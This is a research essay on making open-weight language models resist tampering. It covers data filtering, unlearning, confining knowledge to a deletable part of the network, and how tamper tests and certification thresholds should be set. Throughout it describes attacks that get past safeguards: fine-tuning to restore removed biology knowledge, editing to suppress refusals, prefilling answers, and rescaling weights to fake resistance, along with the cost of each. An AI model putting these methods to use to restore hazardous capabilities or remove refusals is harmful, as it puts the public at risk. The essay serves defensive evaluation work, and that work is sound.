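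The researchers then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. One was trained on the unfiltered data as a control. The filtered models did no better than chance on WMDP's biology questions when they weren't shown the possible answers. They did somewhat better when they could see the options, perhaps because the options contained clues. They showed no apparent loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

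For an open-weight model, it matters more whether this ignorance lasts. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models for roughly 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. The main method they compared filtering with was circuit breaking, which, like RMU, scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. They left out TAR because it took a lot of compute, was delicate, and had made models less fluent in earlier studies.

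Even harmless fine-tuning can undo circuit breaking. It quickly stopped working when the researchers trained the models further on Wikipedia articles, but the filtered models showed no more dangerous knowledge than before. Businesses routinely fine-tune open models on their own documents, so a safeguard that such training can remove is a poor candidate for certification.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that researchers do not fully understand how training data gives rise to abilities. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works poorly against toxic language because abuse takes no special knowledge, whereas a scientific fact is precise and appears in a small share of documents, so a model that is not trained on those documents does not learn it.

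They also tried adding false information about hazardous biology, because they thought a misinformed model would be harder to retrain than an ignorant one. This did not help, and the false documents sometimes raised the models' scores, which may be because the vocabulary and context helped the models guess.

The study has limits, most of them acknowledged in the paper. The questions test harmless knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The models were weaker than others of their size and had not been trained as assistants. Stronger attacks might have succeeded, and 10,000 steps is not many for an attacker with good data. Still, this is the best evidence so far that a developer can make a model ignorant of a dangerous subject and keep it that way for a while.

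### Finer filters

A filter that accepts or rejects whole documents throws out harmless passages and lets through scraps of the unwanted subject in documents about something else. A model can learn from such scraps. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove knowledge of medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous field, while preserving knowledge of the neighbouring field of biology.

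Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. When trained on token-filtered data, the largest predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth of the computing power. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on medical exam questions and lost a little ability in biology, but the researchers detected no loss in other subjects.

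The figure of 7,000 measures how little medicine the model learned, not how much training an attacker would need to restore that knowledge. To measure resistance, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, this took 13 times as many tokens with the best token filter as with RMU, but only 1.5 times as many with the document filter. As models grew, filtering left a wider gap in their knowledge, but an attacker could close it with a smaller share of the computing power used in the original training. The same was true of RMU, to a greater degree. A developer therefore cannot assume that a filter that works well on a small model will resist tampering equally well on a large one.

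Filtering also depends on the classifier's accuracy. When Rathi and Radford added errors to the labels, even a small increase made an accurate filter significantly less effective. A stricter setting could make up for a poor classifier, but the model would lose some of its other knowledge.

### Confining knowledge to one part of the model

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier built by O'Brien and colleagues can catch 98 per cent of the hazardous documents, but that fewer than half of the documents it then flags are hazardous. The paper proposes a method that tolerates errors better. Developers steer the dangerous material into a part of the network that they can later delete, instead of withholding it.

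One method reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject before training begins. Text that a classifier has flagged can adjust only this part. The method switches the reserved part off for some of the clearly harmless text, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. All other text trains the whole network normally. After training, the method sets the reserved weights to zero.

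The method still works when the classifier misses some text, because the model has already begun to store what it learns about the subject in the reserved part, and most of what it learns from unflagged examples goes there too. In one experiment, Shilov and colleagues removed Spanish from a small bilingual model. With 40 per cent of the Spanish text unflagged, the rest of the network learned no more from that unflagged text than an ordinary model would have learned from about a fiftieth as much.

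The new method also removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Fine-tuning took 350 steps to bring the biology back, compared with 50 after RMU. It also took 350 steps when a strict filter had left biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science out of the training data, and 325 when a filter had left out biology alone. So the new method was about as durable as the strict filter, and it kept more of the neighbouring subjects. It slowed training by about 6 per cent. One training run also produces two models, so a developer could offer the complete one to vetted biologists and publish the one without biology.

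The Wikipedia model has 254 million parameters, less than a twenty-fifth as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. It was too small to give meaningful answers on tests of dangerous knowledge, so Shilov and colleagues measured only how well it predicted biology text. They call the work a proof of concept.

All three studies found that ordinary document filtering outperformed unlearning, but the size of its advantage remains uncertain. Rathi and Radford found a 1.5-fold advantage, Shilov and colleagues about 6.5-fold, and O'Brien and colleagues more than tenfold. The studies used different models, subjects, rival methods and criteria for when a capability counts as restored, so a certifier could not apply a figure from one of them to another developer's model.

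### Why a model has no barrel

In ordinary pretraining, each batch of text adjusts weights throughout the network, so a language model's knowledge of viruses ends up in the same billions of weights as its knowledge of grammar, arithmetic and recipes. There is no single part that a developer could disable to remove the knowledge and an inspector could then check. Changing the weights that matter for one subject usually disturbs others. Changing how a model uses its knowledge is much easier than finding and destroying every trace of it, and most unlearning methods seem to change only how the knowledge is used.

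Sadhu and colleagues think the knowledge is less scattered than this, citing evidence that models store particular facts in small, identifiable sets of connections. They propose tracing those connections again after unlearning, to see whether they have collapsed or are intact with their output diverted. If this worked reliably, a certifier could use it to measure whether the knowledge was gone. But other researchers doubt that such tracing finds the right targets, and the measure also rises when unlearning has damaged a model indiscriminately. Even the "small" set of weights their own method changed was about 3 per cent of the model, or roughly 250 million numbers.

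Knowledge localisation comes closest to confining dangerous knowledge to a part of the model that can be removed, because the developer decides in advance where the knowledge will go. Even after that part is removed, the model can relearn the knowledge from text an attacker supplies, using the general abilities the developer wanted to keep.

### How withheld knowledge can return

The simplest way to get around data filtering is to put the missing text in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used another AI model to write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then gave their models each question with its abstract. The filtered models did well. Circuit breaking prevented this because it disrupts how a model processes hazardous text, wherever the text comes from. It therefore complements filtering, which withstands fine-tuning better. But every combination of defences failed when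 the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstracts.

Anyone who can find a document describing a dangerous procedure could read it without the model's help. This is reassuring if the model only repeats what is on the page, but less so if it can explain a difficult procedure, adapt it to the equipment available or work out why it went wrong. A filter can remove the procedure, but a developer who wants a good general scientific assistant will want to keep those abilities.

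Rathi and Radford warn that very large models might still pick up a dangerous ability from a handful of examples that the filter missed, or from a few that a search tool adds to the prompt. In their experiments, filtering became more effective as model size increased, but if that happened, the trend would reverse beyond some size.

A model that reasons well enough might not need the removed text, a possibility that Thinking Machines raised but did not test. Whether it does probably depends on the kind of knowledge. The year of a historical event does not follow from anything else, so a model that never saw it cannot work it out. Arithmetic is different. Lee and colleagues made small models that could add and subtract but not multiply or divide. But a model capable of a long written calculation could multiply by repeated addition, even if its developer had removed every multiplication table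 from the training data.

Dangerous biology probably falls between the two, since theory will often leave several possibilities open. A strong model could shorten the list, and someone with a laboratory could test what remained. With filtering, they would still have to run those experiments, but they would need fewer as models got better at choosing among the possibilities. The models in these filtering studies were far too weak to show how quickly that number would fall.

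Rathi and Radford argue that filtering would be useful even then, because a model that had to work out the missing knowledge would reason about it at length, giving monitoring software more chances to notice. This argument is good when applied to closed models, but only the user can monitor the reasoning of a downloaded one.

### Larger models and cyberattack

Nearly all the evidence for filtering comes from small models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of the field, still cited the 6.9-billion-parameter models from *Deep Ignorance*. Kimi K3, a recent open model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many. Cost explains much of the gap, since a proper test requires training at least two models from scratch, one with the filter and one without. Russinovich could work with models of up to 122 billion parameters because his method modifies a finished model.

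Companies that already train large models could run the comparison, but O'Brien and colleagues found that those that announce filtering have not explained precisely how they judged its success. The same problem has arisen with models that process genetic sequences. The developers of one of these, Evo 2, left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. Other researchers later improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on those genomes. It is hard to say how much protection the filter gave because, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without it.

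The evidence is weaker still for cyberattacks. Lee and colleagues made WMDP's cyber questions harder to relearn, and Tamirisa and colleagues also tested on the same subject. The WMDP questions cover the stages of an attack, using well-known tools and interpreting short pieces of code. A model could do badly on them and still find a serious flaw by reading a large program carefully, which is the ability that worries governments most.

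Because defenders also need security knowledge, Li and colleagues suggested giving ordinary users the unlearned model and approved professionals the full one. An open-weight developer could do this by publishing the unlearned model and selling supervised access to the full one. But unlearning might make the published model worse at programming, a skill on which developers compete.

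## How should a tamper test be designed?

A tamper test has to include actual attempts to retrain the model, because measuring whether dangerous knowledge is left in the weights cannot establish tamper resistance. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They construct a simple model that holds no information about the answers an attacker wants, yet learns them from the attacker's data in a single training step. Even a model that met Deeb and Roger's strict definition of removal might therefore be easy to retrain.

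In a tamper test, the testers state which capability they are looking for and what kind of attacker they are imitating. They choose several kinds of attack and tune each one as well as they can. Then they measure how much of the capability came back and whether the model is still useful, and report the strongest result. A mistake at any of these steps can make a weak safeguard look strong.

### Stating the capability and the attacker

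A claim that a model "resists tampering" can be tested only if it states what resources the attacker has and what counts as success. The developer who left Danish out of the pretraining data could claim, for example, that a competent engineer with one rented machine, a week and any Danish text on the public internet could not get the model to translate news articles as well as a model that had learned Danish normally. A tester who succeeded with a hundred machines would not refute this claim, but might show that it was too modest to be worth certifying.

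*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) compares testing safeguards to certifying burglar-resistant safes. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The paper argues that a developer should either specify a similarly limited attacker or test against the enormous range of changes that real attackers could make.

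Rosati and colleagues express the same idea mathematically. Let τ(θ, A) be the number of training updates that attack A needs before a model with weights θ performs the dangerous task to a set level. If a certificate promises resistance of at least B updates, then

B ≤ τ(θ, A) for every attack A in the stated family.

The fastest attack in the family therefore sets the limit. The formula counts only updates, so a certificate about the attacker's total effort would also have to include any work done beforehand.

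The testers also have to define "restored". *DETER* (2026), which proposes a defence applied during pretraining, uses parity with a reference model. It counts the fine-tuning tokens a model needs to reach parity, then divides by the number that a model trained on filtered data needs. This ratio is useful for comparing methods, but a certifier would also want the absolute figure, because multiplying the attacker's work by ten achieves little if the work originally took a minute.

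### Attacks on prompts, activations and weights

An attacker who has the weights can look for a clever prompt, alter the activations while the model runs, or change the weights themselves. Fine-tuning is the best-studied way to change the weights, but attackers can also delete some of them, compress them or merge the model with another. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that auditors have full access to the model and cover the whole range of possible changes.

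Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, measured how much testers miss if they only write prompts. They applied eight unlearning methods to a model with eight billion parameters and saved eight versions from each. With one more that the developers of TAR had published, this gave them 65 models. They then tried to recover the unlearned biology with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering. These are some of the WMDP biology scores for the best version from each method, where guessing would score about 25 per cent:

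| Model | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM, another unlearning method | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Fine-tuning took at most 16 steps and 128 examples to restore most of the capability that circuit breaking had appeared to remove. A certifier who tested only with prompts would have concluded that almost all of it was gone. For six of the eight methods, a single fine-tuning step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. TAR was the exception, but the model it produced was often barely fluent.

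Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering could warn testers about prompt attacks not yet invented. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two types of fine-tuning recovered at least as much of the removed capability as the best of five prompt attacks. As a harder check, the UK's AI Security Institute supplied a prompt attack that the researchers building the defences could not see. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. A tamper test may therefore give a fairly cautious estimate of what future prompts could extract, although all 65 models were made from the same original model and other families may behave differently.

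Attacks that need no training can be a greater concern than fine-tuning. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested two such attacks on SEAM, a defence meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model, and on a version of TAR that protects refusals. One attack edits the model to suppress its refusals, and the other begins the model's answer for it. On one set of harmful requests, the editing attack raised the success rate from 2 to 73 per cent against SEAM and from 5 to 26 per cent against TAR. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports similar failures in three other models and recommends testing at the level of prompts, internal activations and weights before release.

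These attacks bypass refusals, so they should recover little from a model that never learned the dangerous material. They are still worth including because they need few resources and can quickly show that a model still has a supposedly removed capability and is only refusing to use it.

For unlearned models, testers can search automatically for prompts that draw out hidden knowledge. *REBEL* (2026) reports success rates of 85 and 93 per cent on WMDP questions with models that otherwise scored close to chance. Results like these need a control, because a model guessing at random among four options has a 94 per cent chance of being right at least once in ten tries. Che and colleagues avoided this problem by looking for attacks that worked across all the questions. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) adds a more realistic attack, which puts related questions and answers into the prompt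 to imitate a user who already knows something about the subject.

No published test covers every kind of attack. Casper and colleagues list several ways of changing a model, including merging and distillation, that researchers have not yet tried as deliberate attacks on tamper-resistant models. A certificate should therefore name the kinds of attack the testers left out.

### Tuning each attack

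Fine-tuning has many settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. With poor settings, the attack may fail against a model that has no real protection.

Tamirisa and colleagues described TAR as the first method to withstand the rigorous adversarial tests they considered. In December 2024 Qi and colleagues published a re-examination of TAR and of RepNoise, a defence meant to turn a model's internal processing of harmful requests into random noise. They used the weights released by each defence's inventors and, at first, the inventors' released software too.

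The original software for testing RepNoise always presented the attacker's examples in the same order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the worst run left the defended model almost as harmful as one with no defence. Repeating three of the published attacks on TAR gave a similar result. TAR's developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised the biology score to about 45 per cent. Over five runs, each attack raised the score above 60 per cent at least once, close to the score before unlearning.

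The published numbers fell within the range of the new results, but the inventors had run each attack too few times to show how much the results varied by chance. Qi and colleagues also found that the attacks generally worked better and more consistently with a widely used fine-tuning program than with the inventors' own. TAR seemed to work by destabilising the start of fine-tuning, so they adjusted the training schedule to compensate. The attack then recovered most of the biology knowledge every time.

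Later work has found the same sensitivity elsewhere. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), some unlearning methods slowed the recovery of biology knowledge, but only at small learning rates, and none prevented it once the researchers tried a wide enough range. DETER used the learning rate that restored each model fastest. It also used the same training algorithm for the attack as for pretraining, because a mismatch weakens the attack. A certifier could require developers to tell testers details such as which algorithm they used for pretraining.

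Some defences may depend on how the weights are scaled, which a developer can change without changing any of the model's outputs. Rosati and colleagues rescaled some of the weights in the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance* in this way. Before rescaling, a short fine-tuning attack brought the filtered model to 58.5 per cent on the biology questions used for training, compared with 68.9 per cent for the unfiltered one. After rescaling, the same attack brought the filtered model to 69.3 per cent. They also rescaled the unfiltered model to make it learn more slowly. It then took 225 updates to reach 60 per cent, compared with 150 for the original filtered model. A dishonest developer could rescale a model this way to make it look resistant without removing any capability.

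Rosati and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* was simply an artefact of this kind. They ran each attack only three times, for 293 updates, with a basic training algorithm, whereas O'Brien and colleagues had fine-tuned for about 10,000 steps on a large body of text. On questions that the models had not seen during the attack, rescaling still left the filtered model at a disadvantage of 6 percentage points, down from about 15. But the experiment does show that a certifier must try changes of this sort, which need little compute, before treating the published weights as the attacker's starting point.

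An automated search can do much of the tuning. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) provides shared software for this and uses it to test 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. For each pairing of a model with an attack, the software tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result that left the model reasonably capable. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one attack, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rates how far a model complies with harmful requests and how specific and convincing its answers are.

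The benchmark mainly tests refusals. Hossain and colleagues say the software could also test models that lack dangerous knowledge, but they did not do so in these experiments, so their results provide little evidence about filtering.

Thorough tuning takes a lot of computation. Forty trials for each of nine attacks on 21 models comes to 7,560 runs, and these models had no more than eight billion parameters. For two larger models, of 32 and 70 billion parameters, Hossain and colleagues ran 30 trials and used only one or two kinds of attack. Casper and colleagues consider it computationally prohibitive to test every variation, and say that nobody yet knows which ones a tester could safely skip. A small but varied selection of attacks might find most of the weaknesses, because in experiments by Che and colleagues, three underlying patterns accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how well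 11 attacks worked.

### Measuring danger and usefulness together

A model that produces only nonsense will fail every question about biological weapons. A test that measured only dangerous knowledge would give it top marks. Che and colleagues therefore score an unlearned model by comparing what it lost in the dangerous subject with what it lost elsewhere:

score = (fall in dangerous knowledge − fall in usefulness) ÷ (original dangerous knowledge − guessing)

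A score of 1 means that the model can only guess about the dangerous subject and is otherwise unharmed. TAR lowered the biology score from 0.70 to 0.28, nearly to the level of guessing, but it also lowered the combined measure of usefulness by 0.38. It therefore scored (0.42 − 0.38) ÷ 0.45, or about 0.09. Circuit breaking scored 0.96 by the same formula, although fine-tuning undid it within 16 steps. The formula describes the model before an attack, so a high score is not evidence that the model resists tampering.

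Testers need to check again after the attack whether the model is still useful. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes an attack on 11 unlearned models. Those treated with RMU and a variant of it regained 27 and 30 percentage points, while some others regained very little. Many of the apparently resistant models had changed so much on ordinary text that their general behaviour had already collapsed.

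An attack can also damage a model's general abilities. In TamperBench, one model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell from 59 to 18 per cent when the software searched only for the most harmful answers. Hossain and colleagues therefore counted an attack as successful only if this score fell by no more than a tenth. The rule excludes models that comply with a dangerous request but can no longer give competent help. It might also exclude a real threat, since someone who wants help with one biological procedure may not care whether the model can still answer questions about history or law. A certifier would do better to check the abilities that the misuse requires.

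Most studies measure a model only before and after the attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, argue that this loses important information, because a model that holds out for 400 steps is much more resistant than one that gives way after 50, even if both end up the same. They fine-tuned 11 models for 500 steps and tested them every 100. At each test, they multiplied safety (the share of WMDP biology questions that the model got wrong) by capability (its average score on three general tests). They then added up the results over the whole attack:

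TRI = ∫ Safety(t) × Capability(t) dt

The model with TAR came last, with an average safety of 0.917 but an average capability of only 0.144. The high safety figure is a warning sign, because someone guessing among four answers would be wrong only 75 per cent of the time. A model that is wrong more than 90 per cent of the time has probably stopped answering the questions properly.

Repeated measurement is a good idea, but the combined score would be a poor basis for a certificate. A small model that never knew much biology can score well without any safeguard. The two highest-scoring models had no special defences against tampering. The best defended model scored 0.321 and a comparable undefended one 0.316, a difference too small to mean much when each test had only 100 questions. Testing every 100 steps would also miss the kind of recovery that Che and colleagues saw within 16 steps. A certifier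 could keep the repeated measurements, take them more often early on, and report when the model first crossed the danger level.

How the questions are asked can also change the result. An early version of TAR scored about 25 per cent on WMDP biology, no better than guessing. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers instead of checking which letter it favoured, it scored above 45 per cent without any tampering. They also found that three quarters of the questions used to test RepNoise had appeared in the material used to train or attack it. Testers should vary the format and keep some questions out of the training and attack data.

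### Reporting the strongest result

Qi and colleagues point out that the average result published for TAR covered 28 attacks. Twenty of these were variations on fine-tuning with the same dataset. Only two used the kind of fine-tuning that defeated the safeguard, which needs less compute, so their success barely affected the average. A tamper test should therefore report the result of the strongest attack within the stated limits as its headline result.

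The limits placed on the attack can reverse a test's verdict. Hossain and colleagues tested one defence, Booster, against a deliberately weak attack of no more than 64 steps, with only 2 per cent harmful data. On one model, Booster reduced the harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After a full-strength version of the attack, the score was at least 0.82 with every defence and setting they tried. A developer who published only the weak test could truthfully report an excellent result. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) likewise reports that its new defence slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it, and that protection weakens as the attack gets longer or more aggressive.

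Publishing results at several levels of effort would help readers see where protection ends. Kuo and colleagues did this for their editing attack on SEAM. A single setting chosen at random succeeded on 4 per cent of requests. Ten settings that had worked well on a separate sample succeeded on 70 per cent, and all 96 on 73 per cent. These figures count a request as a success if any of the settings worked, which is reasonable for an attacker who can try them all but overstates how well any single setting works.

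Results also depend on who does the testing. Casper and colleagues note that developers of defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples or steps, while the best result from outside testers is several hundred steps. Different methods or models may explain some of this gap, but developers have little reason to keep looking for a better attack once their defence appears to work. Even independent verdicts can change with further testing. In February 2026 the abstract of *TamperBench* named Triplet as a leading defence, but the version for a conference in August concluded that no defence in its suite withstood full-strength attacks.

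### What an unsuccessful attack can establish

If testers restore the capability within the stated limits, the model fails the test, and others can repeat the attack to check the result. If the testers do not restore it, the certifier has learned only that these testers failed with these methods and this budget.

If testers try 40 randomly chosen settings for an attack and none works, they still cannot rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, that the attack succeeds with about 7 per cent of settings. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed. A guided search would give somewhat better assurance than random trials, but neither provides evidence about attacks that the testers did not try.

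Letting testers study the defence is the most useful way to strengthen a negative result. Qi and colleagues call for "adaptive" attacks, which testers design against the particular safeguard instead of choosing from a standard list. They broke TAR partly by working out why it had resisted earlier attacks. Testers should therefore receive the developer's description of the removal method, including any filters used on the data. Real attackers may not have all this information, but they have years to find or infer it. The EU's 2017 trial of its gun specifications apparently included no adaptive attacks.

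A standard list of attacks lets a certifier compare models and makes it harder for a developer to pick lenient testers. But developers can train against a list they have seen, and Casper and colleagues warn that poor tests may encourage superficial safeguards. To reduce this risk, a certifier could publish a minimum set of attacks and keep others secret, as with the AI Security Institute's secret attack, replacing the secret ones as developers learn about them. A developer who failed a secret test would need a way to challenge the result, perhaps by having a second cleared laboratory repeat the test.

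### Proxy questions and dangerous by-products

Most of this research measures biology knowledge with WMDP's proxy questions. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the relationship between such proxies and real danger "muddy" and points out that a safeguard doesn't break at a clear moment. A certifier has to choose a score that counts as failure, even though it only roughly tracks what the model could help someone do.

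Multiple-choice questions can understate or overstate a model's dangerous capabilities. A model might do badly on them but still be able to guide a user through a long procedure. The study of learning rates, however, trained models on 1,020 WMDP biology questions and tested them on another 255, so some of the improvement may have come from learning how the questions work. A sensible compromise would be to use proxy questions for the hundreds of tuning runs, then have a few vetted experts test the models from the most successful runs on realistic tasks that the certifier keeps confidential.

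A successful tamper test creates what the certificate is meant to prevent, a model with dangerous capabilities. This has mattered little in most research so far. Che and colleagues could publish 64 of their unlearned models with little added risk because the original, with its biology knowledge intact, was already available to download. But if a developer had filtered the training data of a much more capable model, a version with the dangerous knowledge might not exist until the testers made one, and somebody might steal it.

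A successful attack would produce a dangerous model, so testers would need to work on secure, isolated machines, limit who could reach the altered weights, and delete them once the certifier had confirmed the result. They could also measure the model frequently during fine-tuning and stop as soon as it crossed the danger level, instead of finding out how dangerous they could make it.

The attack data also need careful handling, because a good set of attack examples may be a well-organised collection of dangerous literature. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports results without releasing new models or hazardous datasets. The settings of a successful attack are sensitive too, because anyone with the published model could use them to repeat it. A public report could give the kind of attack, the effort it took and the result, while the certifier shared the exact settings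 only with qualified reviewers.

Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check the work. Developers could partly make up for this by also removing a harmless subject, such as Danish, with the same method and about the same amount of data. Researchers anywhere could then try to restore that subject in the published model and share their results openly. But the harmless subject might be easier or harder to restore than the dangerous one, and a developer might remove it more carefully because everyone could inspect the result. The open test could therefore supplement the confidential one but not replace it.

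## How much attacker effort should a certified model withstand?

Researchers usually report a model's resistance to tampering as a number of training steps, but a certifier needs to know what sort of person could carry out those steps. An attack takes computing power, suitable data, skill and time, and the attacker may also have to accept some loss of the model's general ability. Researchers measure effort in various ways, including steps, tokens and computing power, and Casper and colleagues list this variety among the unsolved problems of testing. Computing power is the easiest of the attacker's needs to price, and it is very cheap.

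### The price of the computing power

The number of arithmetic operations needed to train a language model is roughly

6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 300 million tokens of biology text. That takes 6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸), or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, about 40 per cent of its theoretical peak. One chip would finish in just under nine hours. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives a median advertised price of $3.92 an hour for November 2026, so the attack would cost about $34.

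The real cost was probably higher. O'Brien and colleagues report that their attacks took about 17 hours on two H200s, newer chips that each rent for a median of $4.61 an hour. If that is the time for a single attack, each attack used about 34 chip-hours and would cost about $157 today.

The same calculation works for a much larger model. *Kimi K2.5*, the description Moonshot AI published with its open-weight model of the same name, lists a trillion parameters, of which the model uses only 32 billion for any one token. The formula counts only these active parameters.

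| | 6.9 billion parameters | 32 billion active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Operations for 300 million tokens | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 5.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| H100 hours at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second | 8.6 | 40 |
| Cost at $3.92 an hour | $34 | $157 |
| Cost on H200s at the slower speed | $157 | about $730 |

These figures assume that 300 million tokens are enough for either model, that the attacker adjusts all the weights in use, and that the first attempt works. They also leave out memory requirements. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion parameters fill two terabytes, so an attacker would need at least 25 H100s just to hold the larger model, and more to train it. Spreading the work over many chips also wastes some of their capacity. But advertised prices overstate what many customers pay. In mid-October the median advertised price of an H100 was $3.53 an hour, while an index of actual transactions stood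 at $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

An attacker who had to search for the right settings would pay more. Forty full-length attempts, the number TamperBench's software made for each attack, would cost about $6,300 for the smaller model and $29,000 for the larger one at the slower speed. A competent attacker would spend less than this by abandoning most of the bad attempts early.

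O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted this attack, and the team found no earlier study that had used such a long one on a model with at least a billion parameters. The best published evidence of resistance therefore concerns an attack that would cost less than $200 in computing. Casper and colleagues warn that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They doubt whether anyone yet knows how to build in enough resistance to be a meaningful barrier.

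### Data and skill

Cheap chips do little for an attacker who lacks suitable training data. For example, training the filtered models on Wikipedia articles did not restore any dangerous knowledge.

Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether needing to obtain training data would hold an attacker back. Much of the biology that a filter removes is in published papers, and someone who knows the field could collect them again. Laboratories write down less about why experiments failed or how a skilled technician rescued them, so that knowledge would be harder to find. Recent studies also find that the contents of a fine-tuning dataset strongly affect how well an attack works. A threshold should therefore specify the data testers may use as well as the computing power. It might allow any published paper, for instance, but no private laboratory records.

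The attacker also needs to recognise a correct answer. Russinovich distinguishes attackers who have no verified facts, attackers who can check a proposed answer, and attackers who have another source of correct answers. He trained models to give false answers. With 64 answers from one of these models, an attacker who could check every critical detail would have got a fully correct procedure for 41.7 per cent of the test prompts, compared with 8.3 per cent for an attacker who could only combine the answers.

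Expert labour can cost more than computing power. Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes an April 2026 evaluation in which an expert cut Kimi K2.5's refusals from 100 to 5 per cent with less than $500 of computing power and about ten hours of work. At $150 an hour, the expert's time would cost about three times as much as the computing power. The expert only had to remove refusals. Adding knowledge that a model never had would probably take longer, mostly because of the time needed to collect text and check answers.

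The standard must also state how much damage to the model counts as failure for the attacker. When Hossain and colleagues raised the allowed loss in the model's general score from a tenth to a fifth, the software found more harmful versions, particularly of two small models. Allowing a larger loss makes a standard stricter, because more attacks count as successful.

### One restoration can serve everyone

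An attacker needs to restore a model's capability only once, because the result is a file that others can copy. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) points out that anyone who adapts an open-weight model can redistribute it. By contrast, a gunsmith who spends a day restoring a rifle has to spend another day on the next one, and the Liverpool workshop had to repeat its work at least 45 times. If restoring a capability costs $1 million and 10,000 people download the result, the average cost is $100 each, but in practice one person or group pays the full amount and everyone else pays nothing.

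The threshold has to be high enough to stop the most capable person or group willing to publish a version of the model with its dangerous capabilities restored. Once that version is public, the typical misuser only needs to know where to find the file, not how to fine-tune a model. A standard for deactivated guns can reasonably focus on the typical criminal, because most people who attempt a restoration that needs a professional workshop will fail, and each success adds only one gun.

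This excludes some of the most capable attackers. A government weapons laboratory could probably restore almost anything, but it would have little reason to share the result. Many people who would publish a restored model mean no harm. According to Casper and colleagues, thousands of open-weight models fine-tuned to disable safeguards already exist. A university group might restore a model's knowledge of viruses to get a better research assistant, then publish the model so that others could check the group's work. Such a group would have expert knowledge, good data and access to a large computer. Fewer people would knowingly publish a model that helps with weapons than one that answers rude questions, but a single publisher would be enough to make the restored model available to others.

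Each user still has to run the restored model. The news site Forkast reports that Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's newer model, is a download of about 1.56 terabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in memory. Most users would have to rent hardware, which may deter some casual misusers. But it would deter them even if the developer had removed nothing, so a certifier shouldn't count it towards the threshold.

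### The attacker's other options

An attacker who finds a certified model too hard to restore can use another open model that still has the ability, work from the published literature, or train a new model. If restoring the certified model costs R, and the cheapest alternative that gives the same help costs A, then the attacker has to spend

min(R, A)

Raising the cost of restoring a dangerous capability improves safety only until it matches the cost of the attacker's cheapest alternative. If restoring the capability costs $5 million and another downloadable model offers the same help for free, the attacker will use the other model.

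For some cyberattacks, A may already be close to zero. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026, and Forkast reports that the model had helped evaluators develop exploits "without pushback". Making a weaker model highly resistant to regaining the same skills would achieve very little. A would be far higher for a model that was much better at hacking than anything in circulation, so a demanding threshold matters most for the first open model to reach a new level of ability.

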